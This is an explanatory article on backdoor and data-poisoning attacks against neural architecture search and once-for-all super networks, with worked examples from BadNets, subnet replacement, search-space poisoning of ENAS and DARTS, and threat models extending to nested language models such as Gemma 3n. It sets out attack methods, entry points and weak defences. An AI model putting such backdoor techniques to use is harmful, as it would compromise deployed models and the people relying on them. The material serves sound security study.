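# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural architecture search and once-for-all super networks

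## How super networks, architecture search and backdoors work

A super network is a neural network that contains many smaller networks, which share its weights. Each of these *subnetworks* uses only some of the super network's layers, channels and filters, and is a working model with its own speed and accuracy. In neural architecture search (NAS), the automated choice of a network's structure, engineers use super networks to compare thousands of candidate designs without training each one. Super networks also let engineers use one file of weights on both fast and slow phones, or on the same phone with a full or nearly empty battery.

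Both uses depend on weight sharing, and so does the security problem. Changing a shared weight changes every subnetwork that contains it, including those nobody has run. The main concern is the *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a feature the attacker chose. Nearly all the research is on convolutional networks that classify images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and produces a stack of output maps, called channels.

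### Searching for an architecture

*Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, splits every search method into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimate. The search space is the set of architectures the method can choose from. The search strategy is the rule for exploring that set. The performance estimate predicts how well a candidate would do on unseen data. The obvious way to get this estimate is to train the candidate fully and measure its accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples held back from training).

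Searching for an architecture by training each candidate separately takes a lot of computation. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, cite an earlier search that used 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 32,400 to 43,200 GPU hours. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, put what seems to be the same search at 2,000 GPU days (48,000 hours), and another, which used an evolutionary algorithm, at 3,150 GPU days. Pham and colleagues identified the bottleneck as training each candidate to convergence, only to measure its accuracy and discard its trained weights.

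### Sharing weights during the search

ENAS treats every candidate network as part of one large graph, whose nodes represent computations and whose edges represent the flow of data between them. A small recurrent network, called the controller, goes through the nodes in order and chooses an earlier node for each one to read from and an operation to apply. These choices define a *child* network.

The weights belong to the edges of the graph. In the paper's four-node example, the first child has node 2 read from node 1 through the matrix $W_{2,1}$, node 3 from node 2 through $W_{3,2}$, and node 4 from node 1 through $W_{4,1}$. A second child that differs only in having node 4 read from node 3 needs $W_{4,3}$ in place of $W_{4,1}$, but it reuses $W_{2,1}$ and $W_{3,2}$ with the values left by the first child's training.

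Training alternates between two phases. The first trains the shared weights for one pass through the training data, sampling a new child at each step, while the controller stays fixed. The second keeps the weights fixed and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, using the sampled child's accuracy on validation images as the reward. After training, the method samples several children, scores each on one small batch of validation data, and retrains the best one from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the search took less than 16 hours on one processor. The resulting network had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for the network from the earlier search, which used far more computation.

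*Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that search with shared weights is not guaranteed to converge, and that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. A child architecture's score during the search is therefore only a proxy for what the same design would achieve with its own weights.

DARTS does without the controller. Liu and colleagues put *all* the candidate operations on every connection at once and let gradient descent decide how much each should count. Every connection has its own set of learnable scores. Number the candidate operations on one connection $o_1,\dots,o_n$ and call their scores $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$. For an input $x$ the connection then outputs

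$$z=p_1\,o_1(x)+\dots+p_n\,o_n(x),\qquad p_k=\frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1}+\dots+e^{\alpha_n}}.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive shares that add up to one. Suppose a connection has three candidates: a convolution with score 1.0, a pooling operation (which summarises neighbouring values) with score 0.5, and an identity operation (which leaves its input unchanged) with score 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1.00, so the shares are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the three operations turn some input into 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the connection outputs about 1.41. If further training raises the pooling score to 1.5, the shares become 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, so pooling now has a larger share than convolution.

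Two kinds of quantity have to be learned here, the scores $\alpha$ and the ordinary weights $w$, and DARTS takes them from different data:

$$\min_\alpha\ \mathcal{L}_{val}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(\alpha)=\arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{train}(w,\alpha).$$

The algorithm looks for the scores that give the lowest validation loss when the weights are optimal on the training data for those scores. Finding those weights exactly at every step would take too much computation, so the algorithm approximates them with a single training step. When the search ends, it keeps the strongest operations at each node, drops the rest, resets the weights to new random values and trains the resulting network from scratch. The mixed network used for the search is a super network, and the scores that decide the final architecture depend entirely on data. An attacker who can alter the data can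 therefore influence the architecture itself, which is the idea behind the poisoning attacks on ENAS and DARTS.

Both methods merge two of the three parts described in the first survey, the search strategy and the performance estimate. A later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), describes these two parts as inherently coupled in such "one-shot" methods.

### Once-for-all networks

In ENAS and DARTS, the shared weights only need to be good enough to rank candidates. *Once-for-All* (Cai, Gan and colleagues, 2019) has the harder goal that every subnetwork taken from the super network should work without further training, with about the same accuracy as if it had been trained alone.

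Their network consists of five units, each with up to four layers, and three of its dimensions are *elastic*:

- **Depth.** A unit may run 2, 3 or 4 layers. A shallower subnetwork always keeps the first layers and skips the last ones, so each depth setting corresponds to exactly one set of layers.
- **Width.** Each layer may expand its channels by a ratio of 3, 4 or 6. Before training the narrower settings, the method sorts channels by the total absolute size of their weights, and a narrow layer keeps the largest.
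- **Kernel size.** Each layer may use a 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 kernel. The 5×5 kernel is the centre of the 7×7 one, and the 3×3 kernel is the centre of that. Since the same numbers do not suit all three roles equally well, a small learned matrix adjusts the centre at each reduction, at a cost of 706 extra parameters per layer.

These few options multiply quickly. One layer has 3 widths and 3 kernel sizes, hence 9 settings. A unit with two layers has $9^2=81$ settings, one with three has $9^3=729$, and one with four has $9^4=6{,}561$, which makes 7,371 for a unit of any permitted depth. Five units choose independently, so the total is

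$$7{,}371^5\approx 2\times10^{19}.$$

The network also accepts 25 different image sizes, which this figure leaves out. All of these subnetworks together need only 7.7 million stored parameters.

Training them is awkward, because subnetworks that share weights interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues found that simply sampling a few at each step from the start led to a marked loss of accuracy. Their solution, *progressive shrinking*, trains the largest network first and admits smaller ones in stages. Sahni, Varshini and colleagues (2021), in *CompOFA*, repeated the procedure on six processors and logged what each stage cost:

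| Stage | Kernel sizes | Depths | Width ratios | Subnetworks per step | Epochs | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest network alone | 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 180 | 172.5 |
| Elastic kernel | 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 125 | 161.1 |
| Elastic depth, first | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 4 | 6 | 2 | 25 | 46.6 |
| Elastic depth, second | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 2 | 125 | 231.2 |
| Elastic width, first | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 6 | 4 | 25 | 60.6 |
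| Elastic width, second | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 125 | 306.3 |

(An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The total is 978 GPU hours; Cai and colleagues reported about 1,200 for their own run. Progressive shrinking raised the accuracy of one subnetwork (four layers per unit, width ratio 3 and 3×3 kernels) from 71.5% to 74.8% on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs.

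Once the largest network is ready it also acts as a teacher. In *distillation* a smaller network learns from the correct label and, at the same time, from the full set of probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes. Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025), in *VillainNet*, write the usual loss for a sampled subnetwork $s$, with weights $\theta_s$, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_s)=CE\big(y,f(x;\theta_s)\big)+\lambda\,KL\big(f(x;\theta_T),f(x;\theta_s)\big).$$

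The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the subnetwork gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the subnetwork's probabilities lie from those of the teacher, whose weights are $\theta_T$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each training step then averages over the set $S_b$ of subnetworks sampled for that batch:

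$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S_b|}\sum_{s\in S_b}\mathcal{L}(\theta_s).$$

This loss is computed on only a tiny fraction of the subnetworks. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so with a batch size of 2,048 an epoch takes about 625 steps. Using the sample counts in the table, training samples roughly 640,000 subnetworks across all the stages after the first. The other $2\times10^{19}$ are never sampled. They work because they share weights with subnetworks that were, and there is no obvious reason why a backdoor could not reach them the same way.

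Engineers can design a super network to have far fewer subnetworks. In CompOFA, Sahni and colleagues fixed the kernel sizes and tied depth to width, so that a unit has two layers of ratio 3, three of ratio 4 or four of ratio 6. That leaves three settings per unit and $3^5=243$ subnetworks, few enough for a tester to go through one at a time. Training took 493 GPU hours, about half as long as for the original once-for-all network, and at the speeds they tested the best subnetworks were at least as accurate as the original's. They attribute the shorter training time to reduced interference, because without progressive shrinking the original loses up to 3.7 points of accuracy while CompOFA loses none. Restoring the free choice of kernel in each layer raises the number of subnetworks to about $10^{10}$.

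### Two subnetworks, one matrix

A toy case shows how training one subnetwork alters another. Take a layer with two inputs and three output channels, whose weights form the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.0&0.5\\0.2&0.4\\0.3&-0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, the narrow subnetwork uses the first two rows and the wide subnetwork uses all three, and each sums its channels to produce an output. For the input $(1,2)$, the rows give 2.0, 1.0 and −0.9, so the narrow subnetwork outputs 3.0 and the wide one outputs 2.1.

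Now train the narrow subnetwork alone, for one step, towards a target of 2.0. Its error is 1.0. With the loss equal to half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent subtracts $0.1\times1.0\times(1,2)=(0.1,0.2)$ from each row in use. The matrix becomes

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.3\\0.1&0.2\\0.3&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

and the rows now give 1.5, 0.5 and −0.9. The narrow subnetwork outputs exactly 2.0, as intended. The wide one has dropped from 2.1 to 1.1, although it took no part in the step.

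Only the third row is private to the wide subnetwork. The narrow one has no private weights. The same is largely true of the smallest subnetworks of a once-for-all network, whose layers, channels and kernel centres all lie inside larger ones. This overlap makes it harder for an engineer or an attacker to change one subnetwork without affecting its neighbours. The appearance of a backdoor in subnetworks other than the intended one is called *spread*.

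### Poisoning, triggers and the road-sign example

*Data poisoning* means tampering with training data to change what a model, or a search, learns. The crude form adds examples with wrong labels. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a *clean-label* form, in which the attacker alters images very slightly and keeps their correct labels, so a person checking the data notices nothing wrong. Some poisoning aims only to make a model worse. A backdoor is subtler because the model must still work well for everyone who does not know the secret trigger.

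In *BadNets*, the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a detector for American road signs. They copied training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, and relabelled the copied stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then trained the network on the originals and the copies together. The yellow square is the *trigger*. They didn't change the network's standard architecture, so the backdoor was entirely in the weights.

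Two numbers describe such an attack. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the label the attacker chose. Here, the detector labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. A buyer who tests the detector on unmarked signs would see a difference of 0.7 points and have little reason to reject it. However, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs improved. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

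An ASR is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a patch can also cause errors in a clean network. In the companion experiment, where the backdoor sent triggered signs to a random wrong class, the yellow square alone cut the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%, so the backdoor clearly caused most of the drop.

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues assume a powerful attacker, either a contractor who runs the whole training process or someone who publishes a ready-made model for others to download. Both can change the data, the training settings or the weights directly. Someone who can only slip a few images into a public dataset has much less control.

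### Whether the shared weights are kept

The effect of an attack on a super network depends heavily on what happens to the weights after the search. ENAS and DARTS keep the winning architecture but discard the search weights, so a backdoor that exists only in those weights is lost. A harmful choice of architecture survives because the retrained network inherits it. Poisoned data can also survive if the owner retrains on the same dataset, but then the final network learns the backdoor during retraining, and the search contributes little to it. Coalson and colleagues separated the two effects in their attack on DARTS by running the search on poisoned data and retraining on clean data, so any damage had to come from the architecture.

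A once-for-all network differs because its shared weights are meant to be deployed. Cai and colleagues got 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet from a subnetwork without retraining. Fine-tuning for 25 epochs raised that to 76.4%, and 75 epochs raised it to 76.9%. They also found that the selected architectures were less accurate when trained from scratch than with the inherited weights. An owner therefore has good reason to keep the weights, which also keeps anything an attacker has put in them.

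Fine-tuning lies somewhere between keeping the trained weights and discarding them, and *BadNets* tested it on an ordinary fixed network. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new detector scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, whereas one derived from an American network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, as a loss of accuracy on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the weights into the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20 before handing the model over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. Retraining every layer might well remove more of the backdoor.

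Some systems keep many subnetworks available at run time. In *Dynamic-OFA*, Lou, Xun and colleagues search a finished once-for-all network in advance for subnetworks that no other subnetwork beats on both speed and accuracy. They store these configurations in a look-up table on the device, and a *selector* switches between them as the processor gets busier or the required speed changes. Each entry adds only about 2 kilobytes, for the normalisation values that differ between subnetworks, because all the other weights are shared. The device therefore uses only a small set of the $2\times10^{19}$ possible subnetworks.

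Each subnetwork in a super network has its own attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. A laboratory test of the largest subnetwork measures only that one, and the device may run another. Testing any one subnetwork would be enough if a backdoor always reached all of them, but Oygenblik and colleagues designed their attack to confine the backdoor to a chosen few.

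## Where an attacker could enter, and what is known from systems in use

Before a super network runs on a phone or a server, engineers gather data, define a search space, train the shared weights, save them in a checkpoint file, and write the selector. The device then loads the weights into memory. An attacker could interfere at any of these stages, but each needs different access and suits different goals.

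An attacker may want to make the search choose a worse architecture, or to put a backdoor in the weights of every subnetwork or only a few. An attacker may also just want to make the network use more computation. Oygenblik and colleagues worked with a once-for-all network whose smallest subnetwork needs 123 million FLOPs (arithmetic operations per image) and whose largest needs 445 million. A selector that always chose the largest would multiply the arithmetic by up to 3.6 and drain a battery faster, even if every answer were correct.

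In the table below, the last column assumes that the owner keeps the chosen architecture and trains new weights from scratch on clean data.

| Entry point | Access and knowledge needed | Possible goals | Does the damage survive retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search data | Ability to alter some training or validation examples; knowing the search method helps | Worse architecture | Yes, through the architecture |
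| Search space or search code | Write access to the list of allowed operations or to the search program | Worse architecture; higher running cost; a backdoor built into the architecture | Yes |
| Super network training | For a backdoor everywhere, control of some training data; for a backdoor in a few subnetworks, also control of the training code and knowledge of the architecture and selector | Backdoor in every subnetwork or in a few | No |
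| Published checkpoint | Ability to publish a checkpoint or replace someone else's; knowledge of the architecture, and of the selector if the target is a few subnetworks | Backdoor in every subnetwork or in a few | No, unless the owner also keeps malicious code that came with it |
| Selector | Write access to its code or look-up table, or influence over the conditions it measures | Higher running cost; lower accuracy; more frequent use of a backdoored subnetwork | Yes, because the selector is separate from the weights |
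| Weights on the device | Write access to the weight file or to memory; knowledge of the architecture | Backdoor, in principle in every subnetwork or in a few | No, but malware left on the device could alter the new weights too |

Fine-tuning the old weights is a weaker remedy than training new ones, since the traffic-sign backdoor in *BadNets* partly survived it.

Oygenblik and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and knows both the architecture and the selector's rules. They say an attacker could gain this control by publishing a poisoned checkpoint, working inside the organisation, or infecting its training servers with malware. They cite no attack on a deployed super network when describing this threat model, and they did not test their own attack on production systems. Concern about these attacks therefore rests on laboratory results and on how people build and share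 these networks.

### Super networks on devices and servers

Dynamic-OFA is a research prototype that runs on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small Nvidia computer for embedded systems. Lou and colleagues used a super network that others had already trained, so their system would have inherited any backdoor the original trainers had put in the weights.

Lou and colleagues also reused the accuracy predictor supplied with that network, a small neural network trained on the measured accuracy of 5,000 architectures. The predictor lets a search discard poor candidates without running them. Its estimates were usually 2 to 4% too high, so they re-measured the accuracy of their chosen subnetworks on 50,000 validation images. An attacker who tampered with such a predictor could steer the search towards a particular subnetwork. This check would expose a subnetwork that was simply inaccurate, but not one with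 a backdoor, because the validation images contain no trigger.

A server may switch subnetworks as traffic changes. *SuperServe* (Khare, Garg and colleagues, 2023) keeps one super network in memory and chooses a subnetwork for each batch of requests. When requests pile up, the scheduler can choose a faster, less accurate subnetwork, and when traffic is light it can choose a slower, more accurate one. Switching takes less than a millisecond, and the system can keep 500 subnetworks available at once. Khare and colleagues tested it on a record of requests derived from Microsoft's Azure Functions service. At the same share of requests answered on time, it was 4.67% more accurate than the systems they compared it with. The traffic pattern was realistic, but this was an experiment, not a report from a commercial service.

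The table of normalisation values in their design would be an attractive target. As in Dynamic-OFA, each subnetwork has its own values, which keep the numbers inside the network in the range that its layers expect. The values take up about 500 times less memory than the shared layers, yet accuracy fell as low as 10% when subnetworks ran with the wrong ones. An attacker who could alter only this table could ruin the accuracy of chosen subnetworks without changing the shared weights.

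An attacker without write access might still be able to activate an existing backdoor by making the system switch to the affected subnetwork. In Dynamic-OFA, another program on the same device could influence the choice of subnetwork by using the processor heavily. In SuperServe, a burst of requests could have the same effect. This is an inference from how the two systems work, not an experimental result.

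### Elastic language models

Some language models now contain smaller ones in much the same way. In June 2025, Google released Gemma 3n, a model for phones and other small devices. Its larger version, E4B, contains the smaller version, E2B, and Google trained the two together (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3n*). Developers can download E2B ready-made or cut intermediate sizes out of E4B by choosing a width between 8,192 and 16,384 for the feed-forward part of each layer (the part that processes each word fragment separately) and, optionally, skipping some layers.

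The architecture comes from *MatFormer* (2023). During training, every layer of a sampled subnetwork uses the same size setting. Afterwards, a procedure called Mix'n'Match combines different settings across layers, and the resulting subnetworks perform well although nobody trained them directly. A hypothetical model with 20 layers and two widths per layer would have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations, of which uniform training would cover only two. A developer who cuts a custom size out of the model may therefore be the first person to run it. The experiments on image classifiers do not establish whether a backdoor in E4B would carry over to such a subnetwork.

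Gemma 3n's launch software did not switch between model sizes while running, which Sanseviero and Ballantyne describe as a future possibility "not part of today's launched implementations". An attacker could not have relied on that software to switch a phone to a backdoored size only when its battery ran low. A backdoor confined to one size would still affect everyone who chose that size.

The selector can be as simple as a text file. In mistral.rs, a program that runs language models, the user supplies a configuration file and the name of a size listed in it, according to *MatFormer and elastic model sizing* in the program's manual. The program reads both when it loads the model, and uses a default size if they are missing. The file comes with the model's description page, so a developer may well download it along with the weights. Anyone able to alter the file could change which subnetwork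 a name refers to without changing any weights.

It is less clear whether Google's newer small models are nested. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reuses the names E2B and E4B, but describes both as dense models and lists separate training hardware for each, 4,096 chips for one and 6,144 for the other. This suggests that the two models were trained separately, but doesn't prove it. Someone assessing a model for this kind of attack therefore can't rely on its name to determine whether it is nested.

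Nvidia has gone further towards switching between model sizes during use. *Nemotron Elastic* (2025) describes several language models nested in one with 12 billion parameters, and lists choosing between them at run time as future work. In *Star Elastic*, Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026) nested versions with 23 and 12 billion parameters inside a 30-billion-parameter model. Their system can use one size to write out its reasoning and another to write the answer. Using the smaller model for reasoning and the larger one for the answer worked best, giving up to 16% higher accuracy and 1.9 times lower latency than using one model for both.

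A tester can examine all three model sizes individually, but choosing a size for reasoning and a size for answering gives nine possible pairings. A test that used only the largest model would not cover reasoning written by a smaller one, even though that reasoning is used to produce the final answer.

### Shared checkpoints and malicious files

Oygenblik and colleagues say that organisations often share pretrained super networks because they are expensive to train, and name GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as places where this happens. Nested language models are also shared this way. Anyone who accepts Google's conditions can download the complete E4B, with E2B inside it, from Google's Hugging Face page *gemma 3n E4B it*.

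One danger of a downloaded checkpoint is that it may contain malicious code. Some checkpoints use pickle, a Python format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run instructions hidden inside it. Those instructions might steal passwords or install other software, even if nobody ever runs the network. A talk by P. Zhou at the 2024 Black Hat Asia security conference, cited by Oygenblik and colleagues, covered ways to find and exploit unsafe loading of pickle files on large model hubs.

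A backdoor in the weights needs no malicious code. The file contains only numbers and loads normally, so a scanner looking for hidden instructions finds nothing. A file format that can store only numbers would block malicious code but leave the backdoor intact. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

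Evidence of one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of the other. Unsafe pickle files show that people load strangers' files without checking them, which a weight backdoor would also depend on. They do not show that anyone has distributed a super network with a backdoor in its weights. The two attacks could still occur together, because malicious code running on a machine can also rewrite the weights stored there.

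### Federated training

Federated learning trains a shared model across many devices. Each device trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server, which combines them. Researchers have extended the method to architecture search and super networks in systems such as FedNAS and SuperFedNAS.

Oygenblik and colleagues hypothesize that a compromised device could put a backdoor in the shared super network by sending poisoned changes. They say there are no documented cases.

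Results from ordinary federated learning might not carry over to super networks, because a malicious device could have more influence over some weights than others. Suppose 100 devices take part in ordinary federated learning and the server averages their changes equally. A single malicious device then supplies one hundredth of the average, unless it exaggerates its changes. In a super network, weaker devices might train only small subnetworks, so perhaps only five of the 100 would train the weights that belong solely to the largest one. If the server averages each weight over just the devices that trained it, a malicious device among those five supplies a fifth of the change to those weights. It would still supply only one hundredth of the change to the weights that every subnetwork uses. The effect in practice depends on how the server divides the work and combines the results.

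### Tampering after deployment

An attacker can also wait until the network is on the device. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on ordinary fixed networks with their Subnet Replacement Attack. Their "subnet" is a narrow slice of one network, often a single channel wide, that runs from the input almost to the output and produces one number. Unlike a subnetwork of a super network, it could not classify images alone.

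The attacker needs to know the architecture and be able to overwrite some weights, but doesn't need to know the weights' current values. A small set of unlabelled images similar to the victim's data is enough to prepare the attack. The attacker first trains a replacement slice $\tilde F$ to give an output near zero on an ordinary image $x$ and a large output $a$ on $T(x)$, the same image with the trigger added:

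$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tilde F(x)^2+\lambda\big(\tilde F(T(x))-a\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term penalises any response to ordinary images, the second penalises a weak response to the trigger, and $\lambda$ balances the two. The attacker then writes this slice over an arbitrary slice of the victim's network, zeroes the weights that connect it to its neighbours, and connects its output to the class that triggered images should receive.

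Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a score of 12 for "cat" and 3 for "bird", and outputs the class with the highest score. If the attacker has chosen "bird" and the slice adds 20 to that score when it detects the trigger, the score for "bird" rises to 23 and the network classifies the picture as "bird". Without the trigger, the slice adds almost nothing, so the output stays "cat".

Since the slice doesn't depend on the victim's weights, an attacker can prepare it once and use it on every network with the same architecture. Qi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training ten copies of each architecture from different random starting points and attacking all of them. On ImageNet they took one publicly available model of each architecture and attacked it ten times, each time replacing a different slice. The median results were:

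| Dataset | Architecture | Attack success rate | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The backdoor worked almost every time, but it was not always well hidden. Losing one channel barely affects VGG-16, which is wide and has spare capacity. In MobileNet-V2, a compact network for phones, the same change lowered ImageNet accuracy by 13.56 points, and an owner who measured accuracy again would surely notice. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 0.02 points for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but the median loss is a fairer guide to what an attacker should expect.

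Once-for-all networks often use MobileNetV3, a later design from the same compact family, so a similar attack on one might also greatly reduce its accuracy. The backdoor might appear in every subnetwork if the slice used channels that they all share, but narrower subnetworks would never run the complete slice if it used channels that only the widest settings include. Qi and colleagues attacked only fixed networks, so this is a prediction from the structure of super networks and still needs testing.

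They did show that the attack can work on real computers, although only in their own laboratory. On Windows and Linux, they intercepted a program as it opened its weight file and supplied altered weights instead. The file on the disk stayed the same, so an owner who checked only that file would find nothing wrong. They also describe a remote version, in which the attacker first uses a known software flaw to run commands on the victim's machine. In selected photographs, the backdoored networks responded to printed triggers on objects such as a notebook and a T-shirt, at different sizes, angles and distances, but they gave no success rate for these tests.

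Checks before deployment can't find a backdoor that an attacker adds afterwards, so Qi and colleagues tested several existing defences on networks they had already attacked. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, did not stop the attack. Neither did Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate and then fine-tunes the network. STRIP blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. It could work when the trigger was a fixed patch. But defences like STRIP, which screen inputs while the network runs, added computation, lowered accuracy on clean inputs, and were much less effective against more complex triggers.

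## Experiments on poisoning the architecture search

An attacker may interfere with an architecture search just to make it produce a bad network, with no backdoor or trigger. Researchers have tried this by adding useless operations to the search space of ENAS and by altering the data that DARTS searches on. Error reached 90% in the ENAS experiments, while the most carefully designed attack on DARTS raised it by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The gap is due partly to the access each attacker had and partly to what the researchers measured.

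### Adding hundreds of useless operations

Wu, Saxena and Jain (2021), in *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search*, gave ENAS extra operations that contribute little or nothing to classifying an image. These were the identity operation, transposed convolutions (which roughly reverse the effect of ordinary ones) and dropout, which here set a random 90% of values to zero. The attacker must be able to edit the list of permitted operations, but needs no knowledge of the task and does not touch the training data.

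One bad operation does little harm, because the controller's reward is the accuracy of the child networks it builds. Children that contain the bad operation are less accurate, so the controller gradually stops choosing it. In *QENAS*, a later course project, Wu and Jain added a single dropout operation that erased everything passing through it, and ENAS still produced a network with a test error of 24.87% on CIFAR-10. The earlier experiments had given 25.33% with no bad operations.

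Wu and colleagues therefore added many copies of each bad operation. If the search space has $n$ ordinary operations and $q$ copies of a bad one, a controller that has not yet learned anything chooses a bad one with probability

$$\frac{q}{n+q}.$$

With six ordinary operations in the search space, adding six copies of a poisoning operation gives a 50% chance of picking a copy at random, and adding 300 raises the chance to 98%. The child networks in these experiments had 12 layers, so with 300 copies about 79% of the first children would contain no ordinary operation.

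Saxena, Wu and Jain (2021), in *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search*, repeated the experiment with a stronger form of dropout and with a new operation that adds heavy random noise. Each figure below is the test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 90%.

| Operation added | 6 added | 36 added | 120 added | 300 added |
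|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 30.93% | 41.31% | 52.38% | 67.97% |
| Transposed convolutions | 22.43% | 37.15% | 63.89% | 64.14% |
| Dropout of all values | 37.60% | 51.88% | 71.16% | 84.31% |
| Random noise | 46.73% | 73.82% | 84.44% | 85.49% |

The baseline with nothing added is again 25.33%, although Saxena and colleagues report 19.8% elsewhere in the same paper for what appears to be the same search space. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, and the apparent improvement from six transposed convolutions is probably noise. The rise to 60% and above is far too large to be noise.

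The controller learns to avoid a single bad operation but not the copies, because each copy is a separate option with its own score and the controller has to learn to reject every one. The reward is also a single number for a whole child network, so when nearly every child is full of bad operations, the reward gives little information about which layer caused the poor result.

Wu and colleagues also blame weight sharing, and its effect can be estimated from their settings. With 45,000 training images in batches of 128, training for 300 epochs takes about 105,000 steps. Every operation in every layer has its own weights, which change only when a sampled child uses them. If the controller chose evenly among six operations, each convolution in a layer would train for about 17,600 steps, but with 300 bad operations added, it would train for only about 345. The useful operations would stay almost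 untrained, so a child that used them would also score badly, and the controller would get little extra reward for choosing it.

### Reducing the attack to two operations

Three hundred copies of one operation would be obvious to anyone who read the list, and Saxena and colleagues call that ratio of bad to good operations unreasonable. They cut the additions to two: the dropout operation that erases everything and a 3×3 convolution whose nine weights lie 50 pixels apart. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so only the central weight ever falls inside the image. With these two additions, error was 90.1% on validation images and 90.0% on test images, no better than guessing.

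This is surprising, because a controller should be able to avoid two bad operations more easily than 300. Wu and Jain explain that the attack broke the shared weights. The gradients grew until they produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. Any arithmetic that includes a NaN gives another NaN, so one bad training step can turn all the weights that a child uses into NaNs. The next child that shares any of those weights also fails, and training it spreads NaNs to its other weights.

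After that, the controller has nothing to learn from, because ENAS adjusts it according to the difference between a child's accuracy and the recent average. If every child guesses at random, every accuracy is about 10% and the difference is close to zero. *Towards One Shot Search Space Poisoning in Neural Architecture Search (Student Abstract)* (Saxena, Wu and Jain, 2022) shows one network produced under the attack, with nine good layers and three bad ones. A controller choosing evenly among six good and two bad operations would pick three bad layers out of 12 on average, so the example suggests that the controller had learned nothing, though a single network can't prove it.

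Only the combination of the stretched convolution and dropout reduced the networks to guessing, and Saxena and colleagues don't isolate the cause. Dropout alone, whether single or repeated, did not push error to 90%, and six copies of the stretched convolution alone gave an error of 42.87%. Combining the stretched convolution with random noise gave 40.35%, and combining it with transposed convolutions gave 36.46%.

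Wu and Jain tried to defend against the attack by resetting the shared weights whenever the networks fell to random guessing, but they described the weights as damaged beyond repair and moved on to an easier case. For that case, they replaced the controller with a table that recorded the best or worst accuracy seen for each pair of operations. Against a single dropout operation, the four versions of this defence had test errors between 42.92% and 56.97%, compared with 24.87% for the ordinary controller with no defence.

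### What the ENAS results measure

Pham and colleagues reported a test error of 2.89% for ENAS after retraining the best architecture from scratch. In the poisoning experiments, the error without any attack was 25.33%, almost nine times as high. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Saxena and colleagues report retraining their final networks, so their error rates appear to combine the damage from bad architectures with the damage from badly trained shared weights.

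An owner who retrains would discard the second kind. A network made almost entirely of identity operations would still perform badly after retraining because too few of its layers can learn. The outcome is harder to predict for the network with nine ordinary layers and three bad ones. The erasing layer would still block whatever passed through it, but information could bypass it wherever the controller had added a skip connection, which carries values past a layer unchanged.

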